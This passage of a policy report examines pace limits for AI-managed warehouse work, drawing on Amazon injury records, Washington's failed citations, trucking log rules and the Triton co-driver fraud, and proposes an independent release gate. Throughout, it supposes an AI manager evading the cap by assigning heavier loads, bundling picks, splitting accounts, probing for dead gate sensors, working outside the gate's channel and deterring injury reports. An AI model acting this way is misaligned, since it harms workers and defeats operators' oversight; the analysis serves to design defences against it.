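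Amazon rejects the Senate report as a whole. It calls Soteria unsound and says it never used it. It also points out that its rate of recordable injuries in the United States, according to its own records, fell by 28 percent between 2019 and 2023 while deliveries got faster. It attributes the faster deliveries to keeping products closer to customers, not to pushing people harder. That may be true, but then delivery speed is a poor measure of how fast anyone picks, and the trend is weak evidence about whether a picker at 266 an hour would be safer at 216. The claim that Amazon never used Soteria is also a little strong. In August 2020 Soteria's team proposed writing up only the slowest 3 percent of workers instead of the slowest 5, and Amazon did so that October, though it later went back to 5.

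### The Washington citations

Washington's Department of Labor and Industries tried to prove the connection in a legal case, and so far it has lost. It had no numerical standard to enforce, so it had to rely on an employer's general duty to keep a workplace free of recognised hazards. The New Republic's *Amazon Warehouses Are Relentless, Dangerous Workplaces* explains that Congress repealed a federal ergonomics rule in 2001, which barred any new rule that was substantially the same, and that the state had no such rule either.

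The Washington State Department of Labor & Industries issued four citations covering three Amazon warehouses. The most serious concerned the Kent warehouse, where inspectors judged 10 of 12 work processes hazardous and named the pace as a cause, according to the department's *Amazon cited for unsafe work practices at Kent fulfillment center* (2022). The inspectors had watched more than 50 employees over three days, using video and electronic motion monitors, according to a Bloomberg article reproduced by the union-backed Strategic Organizing Center. Amazon had refused the monitors until a court ordered it to allow them. About 40 percent of the employees surveyed had been in pain in the previous week.

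The state's ergonomist compared the Kent warehouse with an Amazon warehouse in DuPont that he had inspected earlier (Goggins (2023), in *Annex 3 Declaration of Richard Goggins state inspector in Amazon v Sacks*). Kent's items were smaller and lighter, he wrote, but people there worked faster, and the speed, constant grasping and awkward postures still put workers in many jobs at risk of injury. Three outside experts expected "many more serious" musculoskeletal injuries if Amazon could delay changes during the case (Harrison, Rempel and Adamson (2023), in *Annex 4 Declaration of Drs. Harrison Rempel Adamson in Amazon v Sacks*).

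In July 2024 Judge Stephen Pfeifer dismissed all four citations. The Bend Bulletin's *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial* (2024) reports that he credited Amazon with a robust safety programme and found the department "unpersuasive" in linking high injury rates to specific jobs. According to Amazon, he also ruled that the state had not established that the pace was hazardous. That October the state's Board of Industrial Insurance Appeals declined to review his decision. The department said it would appeal to superior court, which can retry the case on the same record, but in December 2024 ArcaMax still described that appeal as a possibility. Unless a court has since reversed it, the board's decision stands.

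The federal cases settled at about the same time. The US Department of Labor announced that Amazon would adopt ergonomic measures across the company, while Amazon stressed that regulators had withdrawn all but one of their ergonomic citations.

The ruling is a reason not to treat the link between pace and injury as settled, though a failure to prove that a pace is dangerous doesn't show that it is safe. The ruling also shows how hard it is to prove that link after the fact, job by job, against an employer that holds most of the data. To enforce a limit of 216 picks an hour, an inspector would only have to count picks. Washington may still adopt a pace limit. In 2023 its legislature lifted a ban on ergonomics rules, and the state's Department of Labor & Industries can now adopt one such rule in any 12-month period, with none taking effect before July 2026.

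### What a capped manager can still change

Goggins's comparison of Kent and DuPont suggests a problem with limiting any single quantity. Kent had lighter items and a faster pace than DuPont. A manager that can't raise the pace may assign heavier items instead.

The standard economic treatment is *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. In their model, an agent divides its effort among several tasks, some easier for the employer to measure than others. If the tasks compete for effort, a strong reward for the measured one draws effort away from the rest, and the employer may do better with a flat wage. A cap works in the opposite direction by removing the return from one activity, so effort moves to others that are still rewarded.

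A simple version has two activities. Let *n* be picks per hour and *w* the weight of each pick, both in convenient units. Pushing either one costs the manager something, such as mistakes, slowdowns or resignations, and pushing both together costs extra:

*C(n, w) = ½n² + ½w² + k·n·w*, with *k* between 0 and 1

If each unit of weight earns the manager *b*, it increases the weight until one more unit costs as much as it earns:

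*w + k·n = b*, so *w = b − k·n*

Cutting *n* by one unit therefore raises *w* by *k*. In a warehouse, weight and pace interact because people lifting heavy things work more slowly. Without that interaction, *k* would be zero and the cap would have no side effect.

In Holmström and Milgrom's model, the agent makes the effort itself, so exhaustion limits what it will do. An AI manager has no such limit because the workers make the effort.

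Suppose an AI manager is rewarded for each kilogram shipped. It can send heavy goods either to a slow station with a hoist or to people who pick by hand. Hand pickers can sustain 266 picks an hour when they handle mostly light goods and average 4 kg per pick, and 210 when they get more of the heavy goods and average 5 kg.

| | 4 kg per pick | 5 kg per pick |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest pace workers can keep up | 266 an hour | 210 an hour |
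| Weight moved per hour, no cap | 1,064 kg | 1,050 kg |
| Weight moved per hour, cap of 216 picks | 864 kg | 1,050 kg |

Without a cap, the manager slightly favors the lighter goods. With a cap of 216 picks an hour, workers can move 864 kg an hour of the lighter goods or 1,050 kg of the heavier ones, so the manager switches to the heavier goods. The release gate never holds back a task, because nobody reaches the cap. Its log records full compliance and a pace 21 percent below the old one, but workers still move almost as much weight as before, and each lift is a quarter heavier.

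The operator can add a second cap, on kilograms per hour, and Soteria's finding about cumulative weight suggests that it should. That still leaves the manager free to choose which shelves people reach into. The lifting equation of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, revised in the early 1990s, shows how to combine several of these factors. It starts with 23 kg for a lift in ideal conditions and reduces that for reach, height, vertical travel, twisting, frequency and grip. The factor for reach is 25 divided by the horizontal distance in centimetres between the hands and the ankles, so taking hold of a box at 50 cm instead of 25 halves the recommended weight. (The equation is for two-handed lifts, so it suits unloading a truck better than picking small items off a shelf.)

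A combined index leaves fewer gaps, but it needs a weight and a position for every task. If those come from a product catalogue that the manager maintains, it has level 3 access to its own limit. A plain count of picks is cruder but much harder to falsify. Several crude caps, each with its own simple counter, are probably better than one combined index that relies on the manager's data.

The manager can also get around an hourly cap by lengthening shifts. At 216 picks an hour, a twelve-hour shift with the same hour of breaks allows 2,376 picks, almost the 2,398 that the limit was supposed to prevent. A cap per shift stops that, but the manager can add shifts. Five shifts a week at the cap come to 9,700 picks, more than the 9,592 from four shifts at the old average. A cap for the shift alone also lets the manager pack all 1,940 picks into the first six hours. So the limit has to apply by the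 hour, by the shift and by the week, much as driving-hours rules cover more than one period.

The cap also frees time. At the old pace of 13.5 seconds a pick, 1,940 picks take about 7 hours and 17 minutes, which leaves an hour and 43 minutes of the working day. A manager scored on output has an incentive to fill that time with other work, whereas Elderwand's estimate of the benefit assumes, in effect, that it will be easier for workers. If the gate holds back picks but not other tasks, the manager can send pickers to unload trucks, a job that at Kent involved boxes of up to 50 pounds. In a warehouse where people walk to the goods, it can also move stock to cheaper shelves further away, so that pickers spend the time walking. Or it can cut the staff who fetch empty containers and clear jams, and leave that work to the pickers.

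Some of this extra work would not appear in any count. Cheon and Erickson (2025), in *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, spent two years studying Amazon warehouse workers and interviewed 16 of them. They describe discrepancies between the labour that the tracking system records and the labour that people do, which somebody has to sort out by hand. A gate that relies on the same scans would miss the same work. They also describe workers' "tricks" for coping with the system, so an operator should expect workers as well as managers to adapt to whatever the cap counts, especially if their pay or jobs depend on speed.

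Holmström and Milgrom's work suggests weakening the reward, which does not require measuring everything. In the example, the operator could stop crediting the manager for anything above 864 kg an hour, the amount that 216 ordinary picks would move. The manager would then gain nothing extra from heavier goods, and a small penalty for sending them to hand pickers would give it a reason not to. If the operator caps the pace but keeps rewarding unlimited output, the manager has a reason to look for every quantity the cap doesn't count.

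### What existing laws limit

California, New York, Minnesota and Washington have passed laws on warehouse quotas, but none of these laws sets a maximum number of tasks per hour. They mostly require employers to tell workers their quotas and to leave time for breaks. US poultry plants do have a numerical speed limit, though its purpose is food inspection.

| Rule | What it requires | Sets a pace? |
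|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Minnesota quota laws | Disclosure of quotas, which must not interfere with required meal and rest breaks | No |
| Washington quota law | Disclosure of quotas, which must allow for breaks, toilet visits and fetching tools and safety equipment | No |
| New York injury-reduction law | A programme to identify and minimise ergonomic risks | No |
| Federal poultry rule | A maximum speed for the evisceration line | Yes, in birds per minute |

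A rule about breaks rules out only extreme paces. A worker who takes 10.8 seconds per pick can make 3,000 picks in nine working hours. If workers can physically do that and still take their breaks, the rule allows a quota of 3,000, although it is 55 percent above Elderwand's limit. Washington's list is more useful because it includes time to fetch safety equipment, a step that a rushed worker skips. The Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Another Amazon fulfillment center cited for unsafe conditions* sets out those requirements.

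States have enforced the laws in some cases. California issued two citations against Amazon in May 2024, according to Insurance Journal. Washington issued its first citation to a Safeway distribution center in Auburn and fined it a little over $26,000. Safeway often tracked workers' breaks and movements to the minute to enforce "strict and frequently changing" quotas, according to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Warehouse quota violations result in fines for Auburn distribution center* (2025).

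A disclosure law is hard to apply when targets change often, and an AI manager could change them every few minutes. It could also set no targets and message whoever seems slow. Amazon already says that it doesn't use fixed quotas. One employee at its Staten Island warehouse wrote to the state that supervisors had asked for 150 units an hour while managers called 250 the "new normal" in internal messages, and that nobody had given workers any of this in writing. Irizarry Aponte reports in *State Probes Alleged Amazon Safety Violations at Staten Island Warehouse* that New York's labour department is investigating.

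Amazon instead describes a relative standard. It bases expectations on what the team at a site is achieving in a given week, and says it therefore asks only for what the vast majority have shown they can do. But if everyone speeds up by 10 percent to stay clear of the bottom, the expectation rises by 10 percent and somebody is still at the bottom. A pace cap therefore has to be an absolute number, and the manager must not be able to derive it from recent performance.

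The poultry rule sets an absolute limit, but it limits line speed, which is the wrong measure for protecting workers. Chicken plants under the US Department of Agriculture's newer inspection system may run their evisceration lines at 140 birds a minute, and some have waivers that allow 175. In March 2025 the department said it would extend the waivers, stop requiring worker-safety data from the plants that hold them, and raise the general limit. In February 2026 it proposed 175 for all plants under the newer system.

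How fast each person on a line must work depends on staffing as well as line speed. If 35 people share one step on a line running at 140 birds a minute, each handles four birds a minute. With 28 people, each handles five. If the line runs at 175 birds a minute with 50 people on the step, each handles only 3.5. So a plant, or an AI manager that controls its rota, can obey a limit on line speed and still make people work faster by leaving positions empty.

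The *Poultry Processing Line Speed Evaluation Study* (2025), which the department commissioned, found that 81 percent of the workers it assessed were at high risk of musculoskeletal disorders. The risk was more closely related to the number of pieces each worker handled per minute than to the speed of the evisceration line. The department has cited the lack of a direct link between line speed and injuries as grounds for faster lines, but the study gives at least as good a reason to limit pieces per worker.

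## Enforcing the limit with a separate system

Elderwand's analysts proposed a way to hold pickers to 1,940 picks a shift. In May 2021 Amazon had introduced Mind & Body Moments, a program that shows a thirty-second message on workers' screens every hour, suggesting a stretch or a breathing exercise. The analysts wanted the program to also track each picker's rate and, if the picker was working too fast for the limit, stop assigning tasks and tell them to take a break. New tasks would appear only when the break was over, which makes the proposal very nearly a release gate.

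According to Amazon's lawyers, the idea got as far as a "pre-pilot". The analysts had designed this trial to measure disruption to operations, with too few people to show any effect on injuries. The lawyers told the Senate HELP Committee that the tool had not worked. They cited an Amazon witness who testified that "it was not able to enforce the upper limits" because of the way the program sampled people's work. Amazon gave the committee no data from the trial. Its senior manager for ergonomics, who the lawyers said had led Elderwand, testified that he did not know whether the pre-pilot had taken place. The committee points out that Amazon could simply have lowered the rates it expected.

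The technical objection is still plausible, because a program that samples someone's work can't detect when the 1,940th pick happens. The existing breaks were also far too short. The average picker took 13.5 seconds per pick, so nine thirty-second breaks would remove about 20 picks from a shift, but the limit required removing 458. To stay at 216 picks an hour, that picker would have to wait more than 11 minutes an hour. Amazon kept the thirty-second messages, although they had not reduced recordable musculoskeletal injuries, according to one of its own documents.

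### How a release gate works

A release gate sits between the manager and the worker. The manager sends each task to the gate, which does the following:

1. It counts completed picks with its own sensor, such as a light beam across the box that the picker fills. It takes no count from the manager.
2. It times the picks with its own clock. A manager that could make the gate's hour run out after 50 minutes would turn a cap of 216 picks an hour into one of 259.
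3. It compares the picker's count with the cap.
4. If the picker is below the cap, it passes the task on. Otherwise it keeps the task and shows the picker how long the pause will last.
5. It writes the count, the time and the decision to a log that accepts new entries but no changes.
6. It lifts a hold early only if named people outside production tell it to.

The count should cover the last sixty minutes, not the hour on the clock. Suppose the manager gives a picker other work from 9:00 to 9:30, picking at the old pace of 266 an hour until 10:30, and other work again until 11:00. A counter that resets on the hour shows 133 picks for each clock hour, well under the cap, although the picker has worked a full hour at the pace the cap was meant to prevent.

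An hourly limit alone also lets people rush. A picker who takes 10 seconds per item reaches 216 in 36 minutes and then waits for 24, which may be no easier on the back. A second, shorter window prevents most of this. If *N* is the number of picks in a period, the gate releases the next task only when all of these hold:

*N(last 5 minutes) < 18*

*N(last 60 minutes) < 216*

*N(this shift) < 1,940*

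A weekly limit works the same way. The five-minute window leaves the picker some freedom, since a slow pick can make up for a fast one. A fixed gap of 16.7 seconds between tasks would be stricter, but it would make people work at a fixed rhythm.

The gate's effect depends on what it can physically hold back. In a robotic warehouse, the shelves come to the picker, so the gate can stop the next shelf, much as the delay that the Soteria team wanted to test would have done. Where people walk to the goods, the gate controls only the scanner's screen, and a worker who already knows what comes next can keep going without it.

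If the sensor fails or the connection drops, the gate should hold tasks until somebody fixes it. False holds reduce output and irritate everyone, and people will soon bypass a gate that stops them for no reason, so the operator needs spare parts on site. Holding tasks is safe only where workers can stop at once, as pickers can. Drivers on a motorway can't, so a gate for them has to act before the trip begins.

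Workers will sometimes need to exceed the pace limit, such as when a refrigerator fails at night and somebody has to move the medicines, but these overrides need limits too. Two people whose pay doesn't depend on output could approve each override and record the reason in writing. The override could expire at the end of the shift, with a higher ceiling still in force until then. The approvers should look at the situation themselves, because an AI manager with a chat account can write a convincing request.

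### Separation in industrial plants

Chemical plants and refineries already separate the systems that run production from the systems that prevent accidents. A process controller might open and close valves to hold a tank at the level that production needs. A safety system has a much smaller job, such as shutting off the inflow when the tank is about to overflow. The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems generally, and a second, IEC 61511, covers those in the process industries.

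Under the standards, a safety function has a sensor, a logic unit that decides, and a device that acts, usually a valve. Its designers must show that a fault in the controller will not compromise it, so they usually add a separate level sensor, computer and valve. The standards grade safety functions by how rarely they fail when needed. The lowest grade allows between one failure in 10 demands and one in 100, and each grade above it is ten times stricter.

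IEC 61511 also lets a plant credit its ordinary controller with no more than roughly a tenfold reduction in risk. The controller is complicated, people keep changing it, and its own failure often creates the danger. The same reasoning applies to an AI manager. An operator can, and probably should, instruct the manager to keep everyone below 216 picks an hour, but the gate has to work on the assumption that the manager does not follow that instruction.

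### What a second gate adds

Suppose that 50 times a year the manager queues work that would take somebody over the cap, and that the gate fails 1 time in 100. The expected number of breaches is 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 a year, or one every two years. (IEC 61508 measures a safety function that acts this often by its failures per hour, but the multiplication will do here.)

If a second gate had the same failure rate and failed independently of the first, the expected rate would be 50 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.005 breaches a year, or one every 200 years. This figure is not credible, because two gates in the same building may share a power supply, a badge reader, an installer or a faulty software update. Any one of these can cause a common-cause failure, in which a single event defeats both gates.

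Engineers often handle this by assuming that some share *s* of each gate's failures hits both gates at once. With *p* as the chance that one gate fails:

*breaches = attempts × [s·p + ((1 − s)·p)²]*

If 10 percent of failures are shared, the result is 50 × (0.001 + 0.000081), or about 0.054 a year. That is about eleven times the figure for independent gates, and almost all of it comes from the shared failures.

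| Arrangement | Breaches a year | About one every |
|---|---|---|
| One gate | 0.5 | 2 years |
| Two gates, fully independent | 0.005 | 200 years |
| Two gates, 1% of failures shared | 0.0099 | 100 years |
| Two gates, 10% shared | 0.054 | 18 years |
| Three gates, 10% shared by all | 0.050 | 20 years |
| Two gates, 95% shared | 0.475 | 2 years |

Removing a shared dependency helps far more than adding a third gate, which makes little difference. The bottom row roughly represents the case where the manager supplies both counts. A false count then passes through both gates, even if they run on different computers and come from different makers, so the second gate adds almost no protection.

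### A manager that looks for the faults

All these formulas assume that the attempts fall at random with respect to the faults. That is reasonable for a tank, because the liquid rises whether or not the sensor is broken, but an optimiser may in effect search for the faults.

Suppose a warehouse has 100 picking stations and the counter at station 37 is dead. If the manager's 50 attempts a year are spread at random, the expected number of breaches is 0.5, as before. If the manager learns that the gate never holds a task at station 37, it can make all 50 attempts there and get 50 breaches. An engineer would still correctly report the gate's failure rate as 1 in 100. A quota program could also come to favor station 37 by trial and error.

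Independent gates help, though less than the table suggests. If each gate does not work at 1 station in 100, the chance that neither works at a given station is 1 in 10,000, so a warehouse of 100 stations will probably have no station where both are broken. But an operator running the same manager at 300 warehouses should expect about three. The formula, which assumes attempts are spread at random, predicts 1.5 breaches a year across the network. A manager that finds those three stations and makes all 50 of each affected site's yearly attempts there gets 150 breaches.

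It has to find them first, and searching leaves traces. Each failed attempt puts a held task in the log, so if held tasks jump from one a week to dozens, somebody outside the manager should ask why. The operator can also look for faults before the manager does, by having people send dummy tasks over the cap at random times and check that the gate holds them. If a gate develops a hidden fault at a rate of λ per year and people test it every *T* years, it is out of action for roughly this share of the time:

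*λ × T ÷ 2*

If the separate system develops one hidden fault per 50 years of operation on average, the chance that it is not working when needed is 1 in 100 with yearly tests and 1 in 1,200 with monthly tests. If the AI manager searches for faults, the interval between tests also limits how long it can use one it has found.

### Driving-hours limits

Nobody appears to have published a trial of a gate that withholds warehouse tasks. The closest large-scale experience is with limits on driving hours. These mostly rely on devices that record driving but leave it to the driver, the employer or an inspector to stop it, so they provide better evidence about recording work than about withholding it. That evidence also concerns evasion by people, not by AI systems.

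The European Union uses the tachograph, a recorder fitted to the vehicle, to log driving and rest. A European Commission impact assessment (2011) called the system "still vulnerable to manipulation and fraud" and concluded that the seals on the equipment were a poor indicator of tampering. The newer "smart" version records the vehicle's position by satellite at certain times of day, and each driver has a chip card that stores at least 56 days of activity, according to the European Commission's *Tachograph*. Since August 2025, heavy vehicles working outside their home country have needed a second version, which also logs border crossings automatically and resists tampering better (EU Reporter, *Stronger and more unified enforcement of EU rules in international road transport*). Inspectors can check the driving record against these positions and border crossings. The tachograph still depends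 on people checking it, and the number of vehicles checked at the roadside fell to about 3.56 million from 4.11 million in 2019–2020, according to the European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(2024)405* (2024).

The United States began requiring most long-distance truckers to replace paper logs with electronic logging devices in December 2017. Truckers may drive for at most 11 hours, all within 14 hours of coming on duty, and may not drive after 70 hours on duty in eight days. In 2015 the Department of Transportation predicted that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year, according to the University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*.

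Electronic logging devices did improve compliance with limits on truckers' hours. Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2019), in *Did the Electronic Logging Device Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, compared small trucking firms with large ones, many of which already had the devices and rarely broke the rules. After the mandate, small firms' compliance with the hours limits improved relative to that of large firms. The researchers' own summary in EHS Today, *Has Technology Made Highways Any Safer?* (2019), reports that the worst hours violations fell by about 36 percent shortly after the mandate and by over 50 percent once strict enforcement began.

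Crashes did not fall after the electronic logging device mandate. Drivers who owned their own trucks had 11.6 percent more accidents, and firms with two to 20 trucks had 9 percent more, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. Citations for speeding and other unsafe driving also rose. In the University of Arkansas' *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds*, Balthrop attributes this to drivers trying to fit their routes into the time allowed. A driver who used to cover 720 miles in 12 hours at 60 miles an hour would have to average 65.5 to cover them in 11. *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) calls this kind of response "offense displacement", a term from criminology.

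The rise in crashes is less certain than the improvement in compliance. The 2019 paper reports only that accidents at small firms did not fall relative to those at large firms and "may have increased". Freight was booming in 2018, and small firms' crashes could have risen because they took on more work or newer drivers than large firms did. Balthrop says that the mandate did not *immediately* reduce accidents, which leaves room for later benefits. Still, the increase in speeding is what Holmström and Milgrom's model would predict when drivers' hours are limited but they are still paid by the mile. The speeding is also a good reason to give a pace gate a short window as well as a long one.

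### The second driver who was not there

In December 2022 a truck ran into the back of a slow-moving bus near Williamsburg, Virginia, and killed three people. The truck driver never braked, and he had been on duty for about 75 hours over the preceding days, including one day of nearly 18 hours. NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between Combination Vehicle and Medium-Size Bus* (2024), the federal crash investigators' report, found that his logging device was working and had recorded the truck's movements accurately.

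It had recorded them under two names. The truck's operator, Triton Logistics, had set up a second account for a co-driver. The driver said that when he ran out of hours, he was to phone the company's hours-of-service department, which would log him out and log in a "new driver". Four former drivers described a similar process. The supposed co-driver had lost his job at Triton eight days before the crash and told investigators he had never met the driver.

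Only the department responsible for enforcing the limit could create accounts. Its manager denied creating extra logins for drivers and said this one might have been "a mistake". The company denied similar claims of falsification in a lawsuit, according to Trucking Dive. But between the day of the crash and 19 December, somebody at Triton changed the co-driver's licence number, which had been identical to the driver's. Investigators could not identify who made the change, because the software was required to track changes to driving records but not to account details.

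Triton's record before the crash was mixed. The federal safety rating system had shown an alert for unsafe driving at the company since December 2021. But inspectors had ordered only 2.5 percent of its drivers off the road, compared with 6 percent nationally, and the company's own safety dashboard ranked this driver above average. Anyone who can choose which driver's hours the clock counts can get around the limit without tampering with the clock.

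The NTSB recommended an audit log showing who made each account change and when. It also recommended that Triton compare its driving records with its payroll. Drivers were paid by the mile, so anyone working two people's hours should have had unusually high pay. A release gate needs the same kind of audit log for its list of workers, and the manager should not be involved in issuing accounts.

It is hard to say how common such evasion is. FleetOwner's *CVSA releases 2026 Roadcheck results highlighting vehicle and driver violations* (2026) reports that inspectors across North America made 53,271 driver inspections over three days in 2026. They issued 146 out-of-service orders for tampering with logging devices, about one per 365 inspections, and 266 for false duty records. Land Line (2026) gives 58,382 violations for falsified duty records over the previous year, making this the second most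 common driver violation. These figures leave out forgeries good enough to pass inspection. Overdrive's *Brakes, tires, no medical card among top Roadcheck violations* describes an overseas office that alters records through the back end to produce spotless logs, and says that inspectors had mixed results in catching such cheats.

American manufacturers have certified their own loggers, and they sell them to the firms the loggers are meant to restrain, so a maker can attract buyers by making records easy to edit. FreightWaves' *FMCSA keeps pressure on non-compliant ELD vendors* (2026) reports that the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking firms, removed 38 devices from its approved list in 2025, over 80 percent more than in 2024. The agency also tightened its vetting that December but did not require independent certification, according to Lockridge's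 *FMCSA Cracks Down on Fraudulent ELDs With New Vetting System* (2025). An operator buying a release gate faces a similar conflict, so the gate's maker should answer to whoever sets the cap, not to the department that gains from a loose one.

### Taxi hours across several apps

New York City's taxi regulator had a different problem because drivers may work for several companies on the same day. Its older rule limited taxi drivers to 12 consecutive hours, but a break of any length could restart the count, according to The Forum Newsgroup's *Administration Unveils Proposed Taxi Driver Fatigue Rules* (2016).

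The revised rule lets drivers carry passengers for up to 10 hours in any 24-hour period and 60 hours in a calendar week. The daily count resets only after at least eight straight hours without passengers. The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Notice of Promulgation of Rules* explains that the regulator combines each driver's trips from all taxis and dispatch companies. Companies have to report where each trip began and where and when it ended, so the regulator can check whether the times are believable given the distances, routes and traffic.

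It makes sense to count a driver's hours across all companies, because fatigue builds up no matter which company dispatches the trips. But each company is responsible only for the trips it dispatches. The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Fatigued Driving Prevention Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of a driver who spends six hours with one company's passengers and five with another's. The driver is over the 10-hour limit, but neither company pays a fine. A single company that dispatched all 11 hours would owe $200 for every trip begun after the tenth hour.

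The limit has a second gap, because waiting and driving between passengers don't count. The regulator allowed for this when it cut the daily limit from 12 hours of total driving to 10 hours with passengers. The two limits are equivalent for a driver who has a passenger five-sixths of the time, but on a slow day, a driver with passengers only half the time can work 20 hours before reaching the limit. An AI manager that dispatches drivers has some control over how much of their time is spent with passengers, and can keep drivers waiting near busy areas at no cost to itself.

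The city also doesn't stop drivers from taking the next trip. It reviews trip records monthly and planned to issue warnings first and fines later. Uber's page for New York drivers describes something closer to an automatic block, in which driving time resets after a substantial period offline and the driver can go online again. But Uber also dispatches the trips, so the same firm manages the drivers and enforces the limit. A separate system for this market would be a shared register, with one running total per driver, that every app has to check before offering a trip. It should block any trip that would take the driver past the limit, including a final trip that begins before the limit, which the current rule excuses.

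The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission estimated that, before the new limits, only 3 percent of drivers typically drove more than 12 hours a day and fewer than 7 percent drove more than 72 hours a week. These figures therefore don't measure how well the limits work.

### The gate at each access level

A manager can know a good deal about a release gate without weakening it. At level 0 it knows that there is a cap and can plan around it, as the operator wants. At level 2 it may know when an inspector is on site, but this doesn't help it exceed the cap, because the gate counts every pick on every shift. The maintenance timetable is an exception. If the operator switches the gate off for updates at 2 a.m. on Sundays while people keep picking, a manager that knows this can schedule its hardest work then, so the gate should hold tasks during updates too.

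Level 1 is slightly riskier because past logs would show that station 37 never holds a task. The operator can withhold the logs, but the manager will still see which of its tasks workers finish and can work out much of the same information from that, more slowly.

At level 4 the gate offers no protection, because a manager that can edit the cap, the clock or the list of workers can get anything through it. The gate therefore needs its own administrator accounts, and the manager must have no connection that lets it change the gate's settings. Even then, a manager with email can ask a person to change them.

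That leaves level 3, where the manager touches nothing in the gate and shapes what reaches it.

If the gate counts tasks, the AI manager can make the count misleading by bundling several picks into one task. At four picks per task ("take four of these"), 216 tasks an hour means 864 picks. Counting items as they drop into the box prevents this, but it doesn't account for a switch to heavier items.

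An AI manager can assign work outside the gate. If it gives instructions by chat, it can ask a picker to "just help with the truck" during a pause, and the gate doesn't record that task. The operator could confine the manager to the gate's own channel and treat any message sent another way as a violation. That is easy with a quota program but awkward with an agent like Luna, which ran its shop over Slack. Comparing the gate's count with what the warehouse ships can reveal unrecorded picking, but not other unrecorded work, such as sweeping.

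An AI manager can get around the limit by splitting one person's work between accounts, as at Triton, or between companies, as in New York. If each login is limited to 216 picks an hour, a worker with two logins can be assigned 432. Giving each worker a single personal badge makes this harder, provided that somebody outside production issues it and the system enforcing the limit counts all of that person's work, including work for other employers that use the same system.

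The manager can also pressure workers to evade the limit themselves. Truckers complained about such pressure before the logging mandate took effect. A court blocked an earlier version of the mandate because the government had failed to consider employers' harassment of drivers, and FMCSA's *Attitudes of Truck Drivers and Carriers* (2014) followed. The devices can also make it easier to pressure workers. LPE Project's *Labor Under Many Eyes* argues that once firms had to buy loggers, they built their own surveillance of drivers around them. A release gate collects much the same data, pick by pick, and a manager that receives it can single out whoever is slowest to return from a pause. The gate should therefore send the manager only "released" or "held".

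The pauses can count against workers. Amazon tracks the time that people spend not completing tasks, and if the gate held a picker for 11 minutes an hour, such a system would count those minutes as idle time unless the log marked them as a hold. A worker paid a hypothetical 10 cents per pick would also lose $5 an hour by slowing from 266 picks an hour to 216, which is a strong reason to borrow a colleague's badge. To make up the difference, the operator would have to raise the rate to about 12.3 cents or pay by the hour.

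## Collecting injury data outside the manager's records

A release gate can't prevent injuries from heavier boxes or lower shelves, so someone also has to count injuries, usually the employer. An AI manager in charge of shifts, messages and duties can influence that count at nearly every step.

### From a sore shoulder to a published figure

When a picker's shoulder starts to hurt, the injury reaches official statistics only if the picker reports it, someone sends the picker for treatment beyond first aid, and the employer accepts that work caused it, classifies it as recordable and enters it in the log. If 90 percent of injuries get through each of these five steps, 59 in 100 reach the log. If a manager lowers each share to 85 percent, 44 do. Recorded injuries fall by a quarter, though the change at each step is small.

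Many workers never report their injuries. Kyung, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, found 20 American studies of the problem. *Traumatic injuries among Alaska's young workers* cites a Canadian study in which 27 percent of young workers who had lost work time to an injury did not report it to their employer or a doctor.

Workers told the Senate HELP Committee how a manager can discourage injury reports. One manager told a man with a sharp pain in his calf that he was faking it. Senior safety staff also replayed footage of injured people at work. A warehouse safety manager said these reviews were a good idea in theory, since they can reveal the cause of an injury, but that many ended up blaming the employee. A woman who broke a finger on a Friday had to answer questions about whether she had really hurt it over the weekend.

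An AI manager with access to the cameras could do this after every report, within minutes and in a polite message. It could also deter reports without mentioning injuries. Black Enterprise's *Amazon Warehouse Worker Fired While Recovering From On-The-Job Injuries, Lawsuit Says* describes a Las Vegas man's claim that Amazon's automated attendance system misread his approved medical leave as unexcused absence and fired him five days into his recovery from surgery for work-related hernias. Amazon said it had not received the suit and could not comment. Even if the error was unintentional, colleagues who hear about such a case may keep quiet about their own injuries.

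Workers who report an injury usually go to first aid. Many Amazon warehouses have an on-site clinic, staffed mostly by emergency medical technicians, paramedics and athletic trainers. US rules list 14 kinds of treatment that count as first aid, such as ice or ordinary doses of over-the-counter painkillers. An injury that needs only these treatments generally stays out of the injury log, but treatment by a doctor can make it recordable.

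An Amazon safety manager told the Senate HELP Committee that the company wanted to keep everything in the building, "because the minute someone gets sent out, it becomes recordable". A 2022 slide deck that a worker gave the committee explains how to prevent "Day 1 Send Outs", Amazon's term for referrals to a doctor on the day a worker reports an injury. Staff at some clinics also followed a "21-day rule" and treated people for three weeks before referring them. A man in Missouri who had twisted his leg went to the clinic for ice every 90 minutes for two weeks. When he saw a doctor, a scan showed a torn meniscus and two tears in a tendon. The federal safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), looked at 2023 injuries at a warehouse near St. Louis that had led to at least one follow-up visit, and found that eight percent of them had led to ten or more visits.

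Amazon denies using the clinics to delay treatment or hide injuries. It says employees can seek outside care whenever they wish, and that the accusation rests on anonymous anecdotes and a citation at a single warehouse. The committee's interviewees volunteered their accounts, so they can't show how common the practice was. But in letters warning of hazards, OSHA also described delayed or inadequate care at warehouses in New Jersey, Florida, Texas and Missouri. And the 21-day rule could keep injuries off the log even if it wasn't company policy. In June 2026, workers at the Staten Island warehouse asked for the written evaluation of their on-site medical programme, which one of them said Amazon must provide. According to a complaint that Irizarry Aponte quotes, they had not received it.

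Even without a 21-day rule, an AI manager could release workers to the clinic only when work is slack, count the visit as idle time, or book the follow-up for a day off. Based on its slide deck, Amazon appears to reward clinics for treating injuries without an outside doctor. An AI manager scored the same way would have a reason to do all three.

Some injured workers avoid their employer's clinic. At an Amazon warehouse in Florida, OSHA found that workers commonly saw their own doctors without telling the company. Those doctors' records include injuries that may be missing from the employer's log.

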